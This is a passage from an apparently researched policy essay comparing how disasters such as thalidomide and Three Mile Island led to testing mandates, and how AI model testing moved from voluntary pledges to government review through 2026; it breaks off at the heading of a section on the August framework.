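| The relief valve stuck open | Performance tests of relief and safety valves | Good, but a test of a valve type cannot show that every valve will close |
| A light misled the operators about the valve | A direct indication of the valve's position | Very close |
| No instrument showed whether water covered the core | Instruments to detect poor core cooling | Very close |
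| Operators cut the emergency cooling | Better training, examinations and simulators | Close |
| Alarms and hidden lights confused the crew | Reviews of control-room design and a display of the main safety readings | Close |
| The lesson of Davis-Besse did not reach the plant | A duty to review experience at other plants and pass it on | Close |
| Officials were slow to get information and unsure whom to evacuate | Emergency plans, drills and prompt notice to the NRC | Close to the confusion afterwards, unrelated to the melting |

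The valve tests were the part of the plan closest to product testing. Companies had to show that their relief and safety valves would open and close under the conditions expected in an accident, including with water as well as steam passing through them. The electricity companies met most of this requirement jointly, through a programme at their research institute that tested full-sized valves of the types installed in their plants. The programme could reveal a bad design but could not rule out a fault in one worn valve, so the plan also needed the position indicator and better-trained operators.

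The NRC raised the pass mark in the operators' written examination from 70 to 80 per cent and required at least 70 per cent in every section, so a good average could no longer make up for failing emergency procedures. NRC's *Task I.A.2* lists several other personnel requirements that took effect during 1980. Candidates had to spend three months on shift as an extra person, and a candidate for a senior licence had to have held an operator's licence for a year. Training had to cover heat transfer, fluid flow and how to limit the damage once a core was failing. Each shift also gained a technical adviser with a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and special training in accidents.

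Improving simulators took longer. According to the NRC's *Task I.A.4*, studies for the agency found that existing simulators were acceptable only for near-normal conditions and could not properly represent a mixture of steam and water. A 1987 rule required operators to take their operating test partly on a simulator. Although the industry was licensed, companies could certify a simulator themselves if it was based on an actual plant, and the NRC would audit it only when it saw a need or received a request. Two commissioners thought the rule too lax because it did not require every company to obtain a simulator based on an actual plant.

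Some of the changes that the NRC lists among the accident's effects had little to do with its causes. For example, the list includes programmes that check plant workers for alcohol and drugs, but nothing in the commission's findings on training or in the sequence of events suggests that anyone at Three Mile Island was drunk or drugged. Overall, though, the requirements matched the failure much better than the 1962 drug amendments had matched thalidomide. The inquiries came before the rules, so regulators could work from a minute-by-minute account of the accident.

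### What the Kemeny Commission did not get

The Kemeny Commission's most drastic proposal was to replace the NRC's five-member board with a single administrator, whom the president could appoint with the Senate's consent and remove at will. Four of the five commissioners opposed this. Carter instead gave the chairman more power over staff and emergencies, through a reorganisation that took effect in 1980. The NRC's ten-year review, *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission*, records that the Senate passed a bill for a single administrator in 1988, but the House did not act on it. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may remove members of independent agencies in certain circumstances, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement*. The ruling moved the United States some way towards the Kemeny proposal.

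The commission also wanted a permanent committee of up to 15 people, including at least one state governor and members of the public, to oversee the NRC and the industry. Carter set up an oversight committee in 1980, but it ended after reporting in 1981. Congress later asked for a study of whether an independent body should investigate nuclear accidents. The NRC decided that its investigations had no major deficiencies and that an internal office could provide the necessary independence.

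The Kemeny Commission also proposed changing the role of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who review reactors. The NRC and the committee agreed that the committee need not examine every licence application. They rejected a proposal to let it join licensing hearings as a party, raise any safety issue and demand a formal answer, arguing that taking sides in litigation would undermine its independence.

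The commission wanted the government to accredit training institutions for operators. Instead, the industry handled accreditation itself, and it took a lawsuit to get a binding rule supporting it.

### From voluntary training to the 1993 rule

Operators had needed to pass a federal examination since the 1950s, but the NRC left most of their training to the companies. Soon after the accident, the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to write standards for running plants and to check whether members met them. They had good reason to police each other, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all their plants.

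By 1982 the NRC had tightened its examinations but still had no comprehensive training regulations. That year, in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, Congress ordered it to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission guidance" within 12 months. The word "guidance" left the industry room to argue against binding rules. When NRC staff proposed a training rule in February 1984, INPO's retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, warned that it would "end the march to excellence". Companies argued that they would treat a legal minimum as their target and stop trying to do better.

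The commissioners largely agreed, and in March 1985 they published a policy statement endorsing accreditation by INPO. They had promised to make no new training rules for two years if the industry did what it had agreed to do. By early 1986 INPO had accredited 131 training programmes and had another 610 to assess. Its main threat against a company that missed its deadline was to make the failure public.

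The limits of that approach became clear at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. In March 1987 the NRC shut down a reactor there after finding that operators routinely slept on duty and had also played video games and held rubber-band fights. INPO had criticised the plant's managers since 1984, to little effect, and it took a government order to close the plant. After the shutdown INPO told the owner's board that the highest levels of management were to blame, and the board replaced the company's president and chairman. The operators presumably knew that they should stay awake, so the case is not evidence that they needed more training.

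Public Citizen, a group founded by Ralph Nader, sued the NRC for issuing policy statements instead of rules. In April 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that suggestions companies could ignore did not satisfy the 1982 Act. The court wrote that an agency given orders by Congress "must obey all of them, not merely some". According to Lochbaum (2016), *Nuclear Worker Training*, the industry appealed to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case.

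The commissioners unanimously rejected their staff's first draft of a binding rule as too prescriptive. The final rule, issued in 1993, required each company to work out what a job involved, train people for it and check the results. It left INPO's accreditation system in place. Like the first vehicle standards of 1967, it made compulsory what much of the industry was already doing. The rule came 14 years after the accident and more than 10 years after the Act that required it.

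While the NRC was making training compulsory, it was giving up some of its own testing. In 1987 it had decided to re-examine every operator at least once during each six-year licence. Operators found these examinations stressful, and one shift supervisor said the week was worse than his year in Vietnam. The extra work also strained the agency, and in 1994 it dropped the general requirement and went back to overseeing the companies' own tests.

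### Safety and cost since the accident

Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, thinks that training became "considerably broader and better" after the accident. Many companies had no simulator of their own before it, but by 2016 every plant had ready access to one, and control-room operators spent every sixth week in retraining. An examiner who might once have asked a candidate to define a term for the pressure at a pump's inlet would now ask which change to the pipework would raise it. Between 85 and 89 per cent of candidates passed the written examination over a ten-year period, which Lochbaum takes as a sign that it was reasonably hard. But a pass rate is weak evidence that an examination covers the right things, since the operators at Three Mile Island had also passed theirs.

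No American power reactor had a core melt between the Three Mile Island accident and 2016, but this is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems. In the 1980s, the NRC's own calculations used a core-melt rate of about 5 in 100,000 per reactor per year, taken from the Reactor Safety Study. Roughly 100 reactors ran for the 37 years after the accident, so at that rate the chance of at least one more core melt was only about one in six, even if nothing had improved. However, that rate may have been far too low. American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total when the core melted at Three Mile Island. If one melt in that time reflected the true rate, several more cores should have melted by 2016, and their absence would be good evidence of progress.

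Near misses continued. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid from the cooling water had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Better operator examinations would not have prevented this damage. Lochbaum also counted six recent events that poor training had made worse.

The cost estimates are no firmer. NRC consultants estimated that 62 new simulators, at $7 million each plus upkeep and staff, would cost about $1 billion over the remaining lives of 134 plants. No study had linked error rates to a simulator's realism, so the consultants relied on their own engineering judgement in assuming that the simulators would cut operator errors by 30 per cent. From this they calculated that the simulators would spare the public 150,000 man-rem, the sum of the radiation doses to everyone exposed. That comes to about $6,700 per man-rem avoided, compared with the NRC's usual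 benchmark in those years of $1,000.

By the same figures, the new simulators had about a 4 per cent chance of preventing one core melt anywhere in the country. That made them poor value for money by that estimate, but the NRC gave them high priority because the total reduction in risk was large. If the true rate of core melts was ten times higher, they were worth the money. The estimate also left out the value of the reactor. The owner of Three Mile Island had lost a reactor and faced a clean-up that lasted until 1993.

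By contrast, the NRC did not require drills in which operators would rehearse emergencies around the plant. Its analysts assumed that these drills would improve performance by only 2 per cent, which put their cost at about $16,000 per man-rem. Neither percentage came from a measurement. The operators' mistakes at Three Mile Island were well documented, but nobody knew how much any particular kind of practice would reduce them.

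### Looser licensing since May 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to overhaul its rules within 18 months. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) gives the deadline as 23 November 2026 and reports that the agency planned to propose 21 rules by July. Congress had already pushed in the same direction with the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress had created the agency in the 1970s to separate regulation from promotion.

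Several changes were final by late 2026, and most of them concern how the NRC reaches a decision:

- In March the NRC finished a new licensing framework for reactors of any type, so that designs not cooled by ordinary water no longer need exemptions from rules written for those that are. Congress had ordered this in 2019.
- In April it loosened the procedure for mandatory hearings, as NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) sets out.
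- In October it let companies support an application with test data from demonstration reactors run under the Energy or War Departments. They must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).
- Also in October it set timetables for hearings in which somebody contests a licence. Most should take about a year and the simplest about six months, where earlier ones often took several years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the rule leaves the safety standards for a licence unchanged.

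In November the NRC announced that its advisory committee would concentrate on new designs and other important safety questions. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman in support. The change is partly consistent with the lessons of 1979, since the Kemeny Commission also wanted to spare the committee from reviewing every application. But the Kemeny Commission combined that proposal with a stronger role for the committee in hearings, which it still does not have. The committee's reviews and the mandatory hearings were both among the reforms Senator Anderson won in 1957.

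The proposals still pending would go further in changing the rules that followed the accident. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) describes the largest, a 553-page document from July 2026. It would let any plant scale its emergency planning zone to its own risks, and would allow more flexibility over warning systems and the exercises held before start-up. Companies would still have to show that they could protect the public in an emergency. Renewed licences could last 40 years instead of 20. Companies could also use estimates of risk to justify changing a plant without the NRC's prior approval.

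The same proposal would focus safety reviews on "credible, realistic risks". The reviewers at Three Mile Island had misjudged which accidents deserved their attention, so much depends on how the NRC decides what is credible. A good argument for the change is that it relies heavily on the kind of probability analysis introduced by the Reactor Safety Study, which had pointed to small leaks and human error when the ordinary rules had not. But such an analysis is only as reliable as its figures for human error, and the NRC's figures for training in the 1980s were educated guesses.

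Other proposals would revise the alcohol and drug programmes, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and drop the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) notes that the numerical limits on exposure would stay the same. E&E News' *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* reports that, under one plan, the NRC could issue an operating licence for a very small reactor within six months to a year of accepting the application.

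The NRC has also cut back its inspection programme, which it had expanded after 1979. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told Nuclear Engineering International that the changes "reflect the high levels of industry safety performance". That performance would justify fewer inspections if it came from other things, such as better training and equipment, but it is a reason to keep inspecting if inspectors helped to keep plants safe.

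The NRC did not expect to finish the largest rule by the president's deadline. In July, Nieh said the commissioners would probably review the final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

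## How far disasters explain the mandates

The table compares the four laws with the rules that followed Three Mile Island, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote under powers it already had.

| Law or rules | Triggering event | US deaths | From event to law | Bill ready? | Regime | Fit with the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug law, 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide | About 105 | 8 months | Yes, but with no safety review in it | Default clearance | Close |
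| Reactor law, 1954 | None | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Licensing | No failure to match |
| Drug amendments, 1962 | Thalidomide | No agreed count; 17 babies with birth defects | 11 months from the German withdrawal, 3 from the front-page story | Yes, for over a year | Premarket approval | Poor |
| Vehicle law, 1966 | General Motors' investigation of Ralph Nader, during a rise in road deaths | None from the scandal; 47,089 on the roads in 1965 | 6 months | Yes, by a few days | Self-certification | Poor for the Corvair, better for crash injuries in general |
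| Reactor rules after 1979 | Three Mile Island | None | 20 months to the main requirements, 14 years to the training rule | No | Licensing, as before | Close |

The elixir deaths are the only case in which a disaster led to an industry's first testing mandate and the required tests would probably have caught the failure. The number of deaths is a poor guide to what followed. The elixir killed about 105 people and Three Mile Island killed nobody, yet both led to requirements that closely matched what had gone wrong. Road deaths in a single year were more than 400 times the elixir's toll, and Congress responded with the regime that, of the three, leaves the most to the manufacturer.

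Congress acted within a year in all three cases where it already had a bill. After Three Mile Island, nobody had a draft ready, and the NRC took 20 months to settle its main requirements.

### Attention and the people who use it

Birkland started with disasters, whereas historians usually start with a law and look back for its cause. He studied congressional hearings on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to see how much attention each kind of event attracted and what the witnesses talked about.

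Seismologists and engineers had formed an organised group that used each earthquake to argue for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so the hearings after them dealt mostly with relief. Among the industrial accidents, the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law, while Three Mile Island had less concrete results because people had already taken sides on nuclear power.

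Advocates matter in this account because attention to disasters fades. In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (2007), the economist Matthew Kahn found 52 mentions of Three Mile Island in congressional hearings in 1979 and 1980, and three in 1987 and 1988. Newspaper coverage of the disasters he studied fell to almost nothing within three years. Hardly anyone else was still asking for a binding training rule when Public Citizen's lawsuit led to one in 1993.

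Counting hearings measures only Congress's attention. Most of the response to Three Mile Island came from a regulator that did not need a new law to act, so a study that counts hearings will understate the accident's importance.

Kahn also tested whether disasters make members of Congress more willing to regulate. He took 380 House votes on environmental legislation between 1973 and 2002 and used the scorecard of a campaign group, the League of Conservation Voters, to identify the pro-environment side. Fifteen of the votes followed one of five disasters: Three Mile Island, the Exxon Valdez spill, the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, the gas leak at Bhopal in India and the Chernobyl reactor accident. He then compared each member's votes on bills connected with a disaster with the same member's votes on other bills that year.

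Members were 5.4 percentage points *less* likely to take the pro-environment side on the disaster bills and 2.1 points more likely to miss the vote. Kahn argues that keen environmentalists take over after a disaster and ask for more. Over their careers, sponsors of disaster bills took the pro-environment side 73 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for sponsors of other bills. When Kahn allowed for this difference in the votes up to 1998, the period for which he had sponsors' records, the gap fell from 3.3 points to 0.7, which could easily be chance.

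The effect also varied widely between disasters. Members of Congress were 15 points more likely to take the pro-environment side on Love Canal bills and 27 points less likely on Chernobyl bills. UCLA's *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), a summary of the study, quotes Kahn as saying that such disasters "polarize the Congress". He stresses that they did not lead to less regulation.

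This is good evidence that disasters encourage more ambitious bills, but weaker evidence on whether they get laws passed. The scorecard usually leaves out near-unanimous votes, which may be the ones disasters affected most. After a day of mostly close votes on the oil-spill bill, the House passed it by 375 to 5. No one opposed the 1962 drug amendments or the 1966 vehicle act in the final votes, so a similar scorecard would probably have left those votes out.

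### How responses differ

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues) compares what governments in the United States, Europe and Japan did after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. The responses range from gestures that hide inaction to stronger incentives, more disclosure, reorganised agencies and tighter standards. Wiener (2014), one of the book's editors, gave a talk, *Recalibrating Risk*, that also listed changes of personnel, heavier penalties, research funding and handing the problem to private bodies such as insurers. Governments can therefore respond to a disaster in many ways besides compulsory testing, and most are quicker to arrange.

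In another talk that year, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) listed factors that seem to separate significant reforms from cosmetic ones. It helps if the government has already invested in a reform that opponents have blocked. Other factors are severe harm, clear villains and victims, an effective story about what happened, and a series of similar events. The last is "proximity", or how far people think the crisis has implications for them. This can depend on technology as much as on distance. Kahn recounts that after Chernobyl, the NRC pointed to the different designs and strong containment buildings of American reactors, and changed little.

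The first of these factors fits the American cases well. Kefauver's drug bill was a blocked reform, and officials had spent four years on the food and drug bill before the elixir deaths. The effect of a good story is as hard to test as Birkland's theory, because researchers usually judge how good a story was by what happened next.

Balleisen also says that reform after a crisis often takes a decade or more. The table shows six or eight months mostly because it counts only the time until a statute passed. A disaster can speed up that vote, but it does little to speed up the technical work that makes a mandate effective. The FDA and the courts took until 1973 to settle what the 1962 law meant by proof of effectiveness, and the airbag rule took effect 20 years after the vehicle act.

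### One drug in three countries

Thalidomide comes close to a natural experiment on how disasters affect regulation. The same drug harmed babies in West Germany, Britain and the United States, and all three governments learned the cause at about the same time. West Germany had thousands of victims, Britain had hundreds, and American investigators identified 17. If the scale of a disaster determined the response, West Germany should have acted first and most strictly.

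West Germany's parliament adopted the country's first national statute on medicines in May 1961, six months before Widukind Lenz reported his suspicion of thalidomide. Many people have since mistaken that law for a response to the disaster, even though it came first, which shows how easily people credit a disaster with any law passed around the same time.

Voit, in *Rechtsgutachten Staatshaftungsfragen Duogynon*, a legal opinion for the German health ministry, explains that the 1961 law gave officials little power. A company had to enter each new product in a federal register. If an ingredient's effects were not generally known, the company also had to attach a report of its tests and of any side effects. If the papers were complete, the federal health office had to register the drug, even if the report showed it to be useless or dangerous. A parliamentary committee had wanted the manufacturer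 to be clearly responsible for safety. State governments could ban a harmful drug, but only on proof that it was harmful.

On 30 November 1961, days after thalidomide left the market, experts at a hearing raised the suspicion that Duogynon, a hormone product that Schering also sold as a pregnancy test, could cause birth defects too. The health office still registered an injectable version the following August. Voit concludes that the office had no legal ground to refuse. He was writing for a ministry facing compensation claims, and patients' groups dispute the account of the facts he relied on, but legal commentaries from the time support his reading of the statute.

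In 1964 West Germany's parliament required fuller test reports, but the health office still could not investigate drugs itself. A 1971 draft law would have let the office refuse any drug whose documents suggested unacceptable harm, but parliament was dissolved before passing it. A 1976 law required proof of quality, safety and effectiveness, and took effect in January 1978, 16 years after the disaster.

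The *History* published by BfArM, Germany's drug regulator, calls thalidomide "pivotal" to the introduction of licensing. The disaster may have been pivotal to the argument for reform, but it doesn't explain why the law came only in 1976. Industry had long kept the state from intervening directly, and by the 1970s there were other reasons to change. European directives of 1965 and 1975 required member states to align their drug laws, and weak supervision at home had become an obstacle to German companies' exports. Thalidomide's clearest effect on the 1976 law was probably a change in the burden of proof. Lawyers writing about the criminal trial over the drug had complained that prosecutors could not in practice prove that a product was harmful. Under the new law, a well-founded suspicion of harm was enough to make selling a drug illegal.

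Britain acted sooner than West Germany, but its system was voluntary at first. In 1963 the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs, whose experts reviewed companies' evidence before trials and again before sale. The committee had no legal powers, so it relied on the industry's associations, which had promised that their members would not test or sell a new drug without its agreement. Parliament replaced this system with compulsory licences in the Medicines Act of 1968, which came into force in 1971.

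The three countries therefore legislated in reverse order of how much they had suffered. The United States probably acted first because it already had a working safety review and a bill to amend it, while the other two countries had neither. Wiener suggests another possible reason, that an event may seem more scandalous in a society used to being safe. Americans had relied on the FDA to review new drugs for 24 years, and they learned that a single reviewer had kept thalidomide off the US market.

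The comparison counts against the idea that a large enough disaster will produce a strict testing mandate by itself, or quickly. But three countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and they differed in many other ways. West German politicians may have been unwilling to reopen a law they had just finished, and the company that had developed thalidomide was German. The comparison also doesn't show that thalidomide was unimportant, since all three countries tightened their rules after it.

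### Disasters that history leaves out

The belief that crises lead to regulation is so common that scholars seldom test it. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of *Policy Shock*, quote Carpenter and Sin's complaint that the belief "remains virtually unexamined". They say their own book does not test it either. They wanted to know how regulatory changes happen, so they chose cases in which some change had followed a crisis.

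Starting with mandates and looking back for the disasters behind them is a sensible way to study how reform works, but it cannot show how often disasters lead to reform. Suppose that five of 50 serious accidents lead to testing mandates. A historian who begins with the five mandates will find a disaster behind every one and may conclude that disasters are a very powerful cause of reform, even though nine in ten accidents led to no mandate. Even a historian who begins with all 50 accidents needs a comparison, because some mandates would have passed in those years anyway.

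All five cases in the table ended in a mandate, so a fairer test would also include disasters that did not lead to one, as well as mandates that did not need a disaster.

The Exxon Valdez spill, which released nearly 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska, led to a law but no testing mandate. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made the owners of ships and facilities pay for cleaning up their spills and for the damage, and it phased in double hulls for tankers. The Bhopal disaster, which killed more than 2,000 people, led the United States to require factories to report each year how much of certain chemicals they released. The reports gave neighbours some information about the risk, but no factory had to pass a test in order to operate. Other disasters may have changed even less. Balleisen and colleagues suggest Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, and mass shootings in the United States, as possible examples.

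*Recalibrating risk* also gives an example of reform without a crisis, the acid rain programme that Congress created in 1990. For testing mandates, *History of Federal Regulation* lists two useful cases, the Food Additives Amendment of 1958 and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976.

The 1958 law required a company to show that a new food additive was safe before using it, unless experts generally recognised it as safe. No mass poisoning prompted it. Food companies had begun using many new chemicals, and a House committee under James Delaney of New York had held hearings on them from 1950 to 1952. The law's best-known provision, the Delaney clause, banned any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Congress required premarket approval for food additives four years before it did so for drugs, and without a disaster like the elixir deaths.

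The link to disasters is less clear for the 1976 chemicals law. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before making a new chemical, and could go ahead if the agency did not act. This was another case of default clearance, but a weak one, because the company had to hand over any test results it had but did not have to run a standard set of tests. White House advisers had proposed such a law in 1971. While Congress argued over it, several chemicals made the news, including the pesticide Kepone, which poisoned workers at a plant in Virginia. These incidents probably helped the bill, but they came after the proposal, and none was on the scale of the elixir disaster.

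No single disaster was necessary for three of the mandates, including the reactor law of 1954. In each case, officials or politicians expected a new technology to cause harm. We can't say how common this is without a full list of testing mandates, which nobody seems to have compiled.

### Timing, strength, content and regime

People who say that a disaster produced a law may mean that the disaster made the law come sooner, made it stricter, determined what it covered, or determined what kind of regime it set up. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

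Disasters best explain when the mandates passed. Without thalidomide, Congress would probably not have passed a drug law in 1962, and when the Exxon Valdez ran aground, the oil-spill bill had been stuck since 1975. The elixir's effect is less clear. Paul Wax, who has studied the episode, told Akst that "it took a disaster like this to get the senators to vote". Ballentine says only that most of the arguments were over by 1937 and the deaths hastened the end. Cavers thought some law was coming in any case. He explains that food and drug companies were afraid to defeat the bill outright, because that might persuade customers that the companies could not withstand regulation, and because another campaign would follow. In each case, though, the disaster sped up something that was already under way. West Germany had no comparable bill waiting and took far longer.

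The evidence that disasters make laws stronger is fairly good but mixed. If Cavers is right, drug companies in the 1930s really wanted a weak law, and the elixir deaths mainly added a strong clause to it. The scandal at General Motors made it hard for politicians to defend a weak vehicle bill. The bill sponsors Kahn studied also asked for more after a disaster. But asking for more can lose votes, and a disaster strengthens only the parts of a bill that people connect with it. Kefauver's controls on drug trials became stricter after thalidomide, while his limits on drug patents disappeared.

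Disasters influence the content of mandates less than the popular story implies. They shaped it directly in 1938, when Congress added a clause to deal with the failure, and after 1979, when investigators reported before the NRC wrote its main rules. In 1962 and 1966, most of the content was older than the event. This suggests that a mandate closely matches the disaster only if someone finds out what went wrong before the drafting ends. Balleisen and Wiener both raise the idea of a permanent body to investigate crises, and Balleisen cites the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, as one model. Such a body could start work at once, while a special commission has to be appointed first. A permanent body would still need time to investigate, and advocates with a finished bill may not want to wait.

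The evidence that disasters explain the mandates is weakest for the choice of regime. The best example of a disaster changing the regime is the elixir deaths, which moved drugs from policing after sale to review before it. But Senator Copeland's first proposal amounted to requiring approval, and Congress enacted default clearance, so the same deaths could have led to either. Thalidomide led to premarket approval in the United States, a voluntary committee in Britain and, for more than a decade, only a slightly stricter register in West Germany.

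Governments seem mostly to have built on what they already had. Congress built on the FDA's existing review for drugs in 1962 and on engineers' standards for cars in 1966. For reactors in 1954, it built on the licensing law for radio and telephones.

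## 2023 to December 2026: AI testing from voluntary pledges to government review

The federal government had much less to build on when it turned to AI. No agency had ever approved or licensed an AI model, and in early December 2026 no federal law required a company to test one before release. Yet by then officials were examining the most capable models before their public release, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had held back a launch at the government's request. Most of this change came between April and August 2026.

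### Pledges, a veto and a disclosure law

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test the safety and security of their AI systems before releasing them. Each company decided what to test and how well a model had to do, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further on one point. It legally required companies training the largest models to notify the government and hand over their safety test results, but this wasn't a condition of selling the model. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how his administration set out to win a race with China by removing regulation it considered burdensome.

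Governments had meanwhile begun testing models, with the companies' permission. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, and the United States created a counterpart in the Commerce Department. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes tested models from both companies later that year, but neither institute could stop a release. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

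California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, made the first serious attempt to make safety testing compulsory. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, assess whether a model could help cause mass casualties or comparable damage, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

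Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He argued that a smaller model might be just as dangerous, and that the law could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53. It kept the safety plan but dropped the ban on risky releases, the yearly audit and the shutdown requirement.

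### What the state and European laws compel

SB 53 covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Developers choose their own tests, but the state can fine them if they don't do what they said they would.

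*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California applies SB 53 matters beyond the state. New York has already borrowed from the law. Its legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with SB 53's, word for word, according to the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer (*We're in the dumbest timeline*). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

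In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require such audits. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* contrasts the vote with a year of efforts by opponents of regulation to prevent federal action.

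The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a testing mandate. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Companies must also reduce the serious risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, according to the technology news site The Next Web, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like a carmaker, the company still decides when to launch its product, but it lacks the exact standards that carmakers test against.

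| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Independent audit | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Yearly, from 2028 | No |
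| European Union, AI Act | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model | No |

### Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking computer systems. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, dates the federal government's change of course to that announcement.

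The news also influenced Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a national AI law that would override state laws. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking ability had motivated her. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, came out in June. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft reused text from several older bipartisan bills, including one that would give CAISI a statutory basis. The draft could also have overridden the three state laws on frontier developers.

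President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June. Much of it concerns the government's own defences, such as a clearing house for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, explains the part on new models.

Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it more broadly. After that, the order envisages a limited release to "trusted partners" that the company chooses with the government.

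The classified tests determine which models the framework covers, but a model doesn't have to pass them before its public release. The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The 30 days resemble the wait before a company can begin testing a new drug on people, but the FDA can order a hold during that wait, and the June order gives nobody that power.

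Levi and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Skadden, saw the order as continuing the 2023 pledges with a new emphasis on cybersecurity. They called the American approach "comparatively light-touch" next to Europe's. But they warned that a company that stayed out of the framework might find it harder to win government contracts, and that the framework could become the basis for more substantial oversight.

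### Two models go offline

The government could also use export controls to take a model away from the public. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied them to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both.

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. A company that offers a model to anyone with an internet connection can't easily keep every foreigner out, which is probably why the controls took the models away from Americans too. The government later eased them. By 9 November Anthropic was offering a newer version of Fable to the general public, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for the matching version of Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

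OpenAI was the next company with a major model to launch. It had shown the government its plans and what GPT-5.6 could do, and on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, publicly called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but was holding back "at the request of the US government". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

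### The August framework and the charge of de facto licensing

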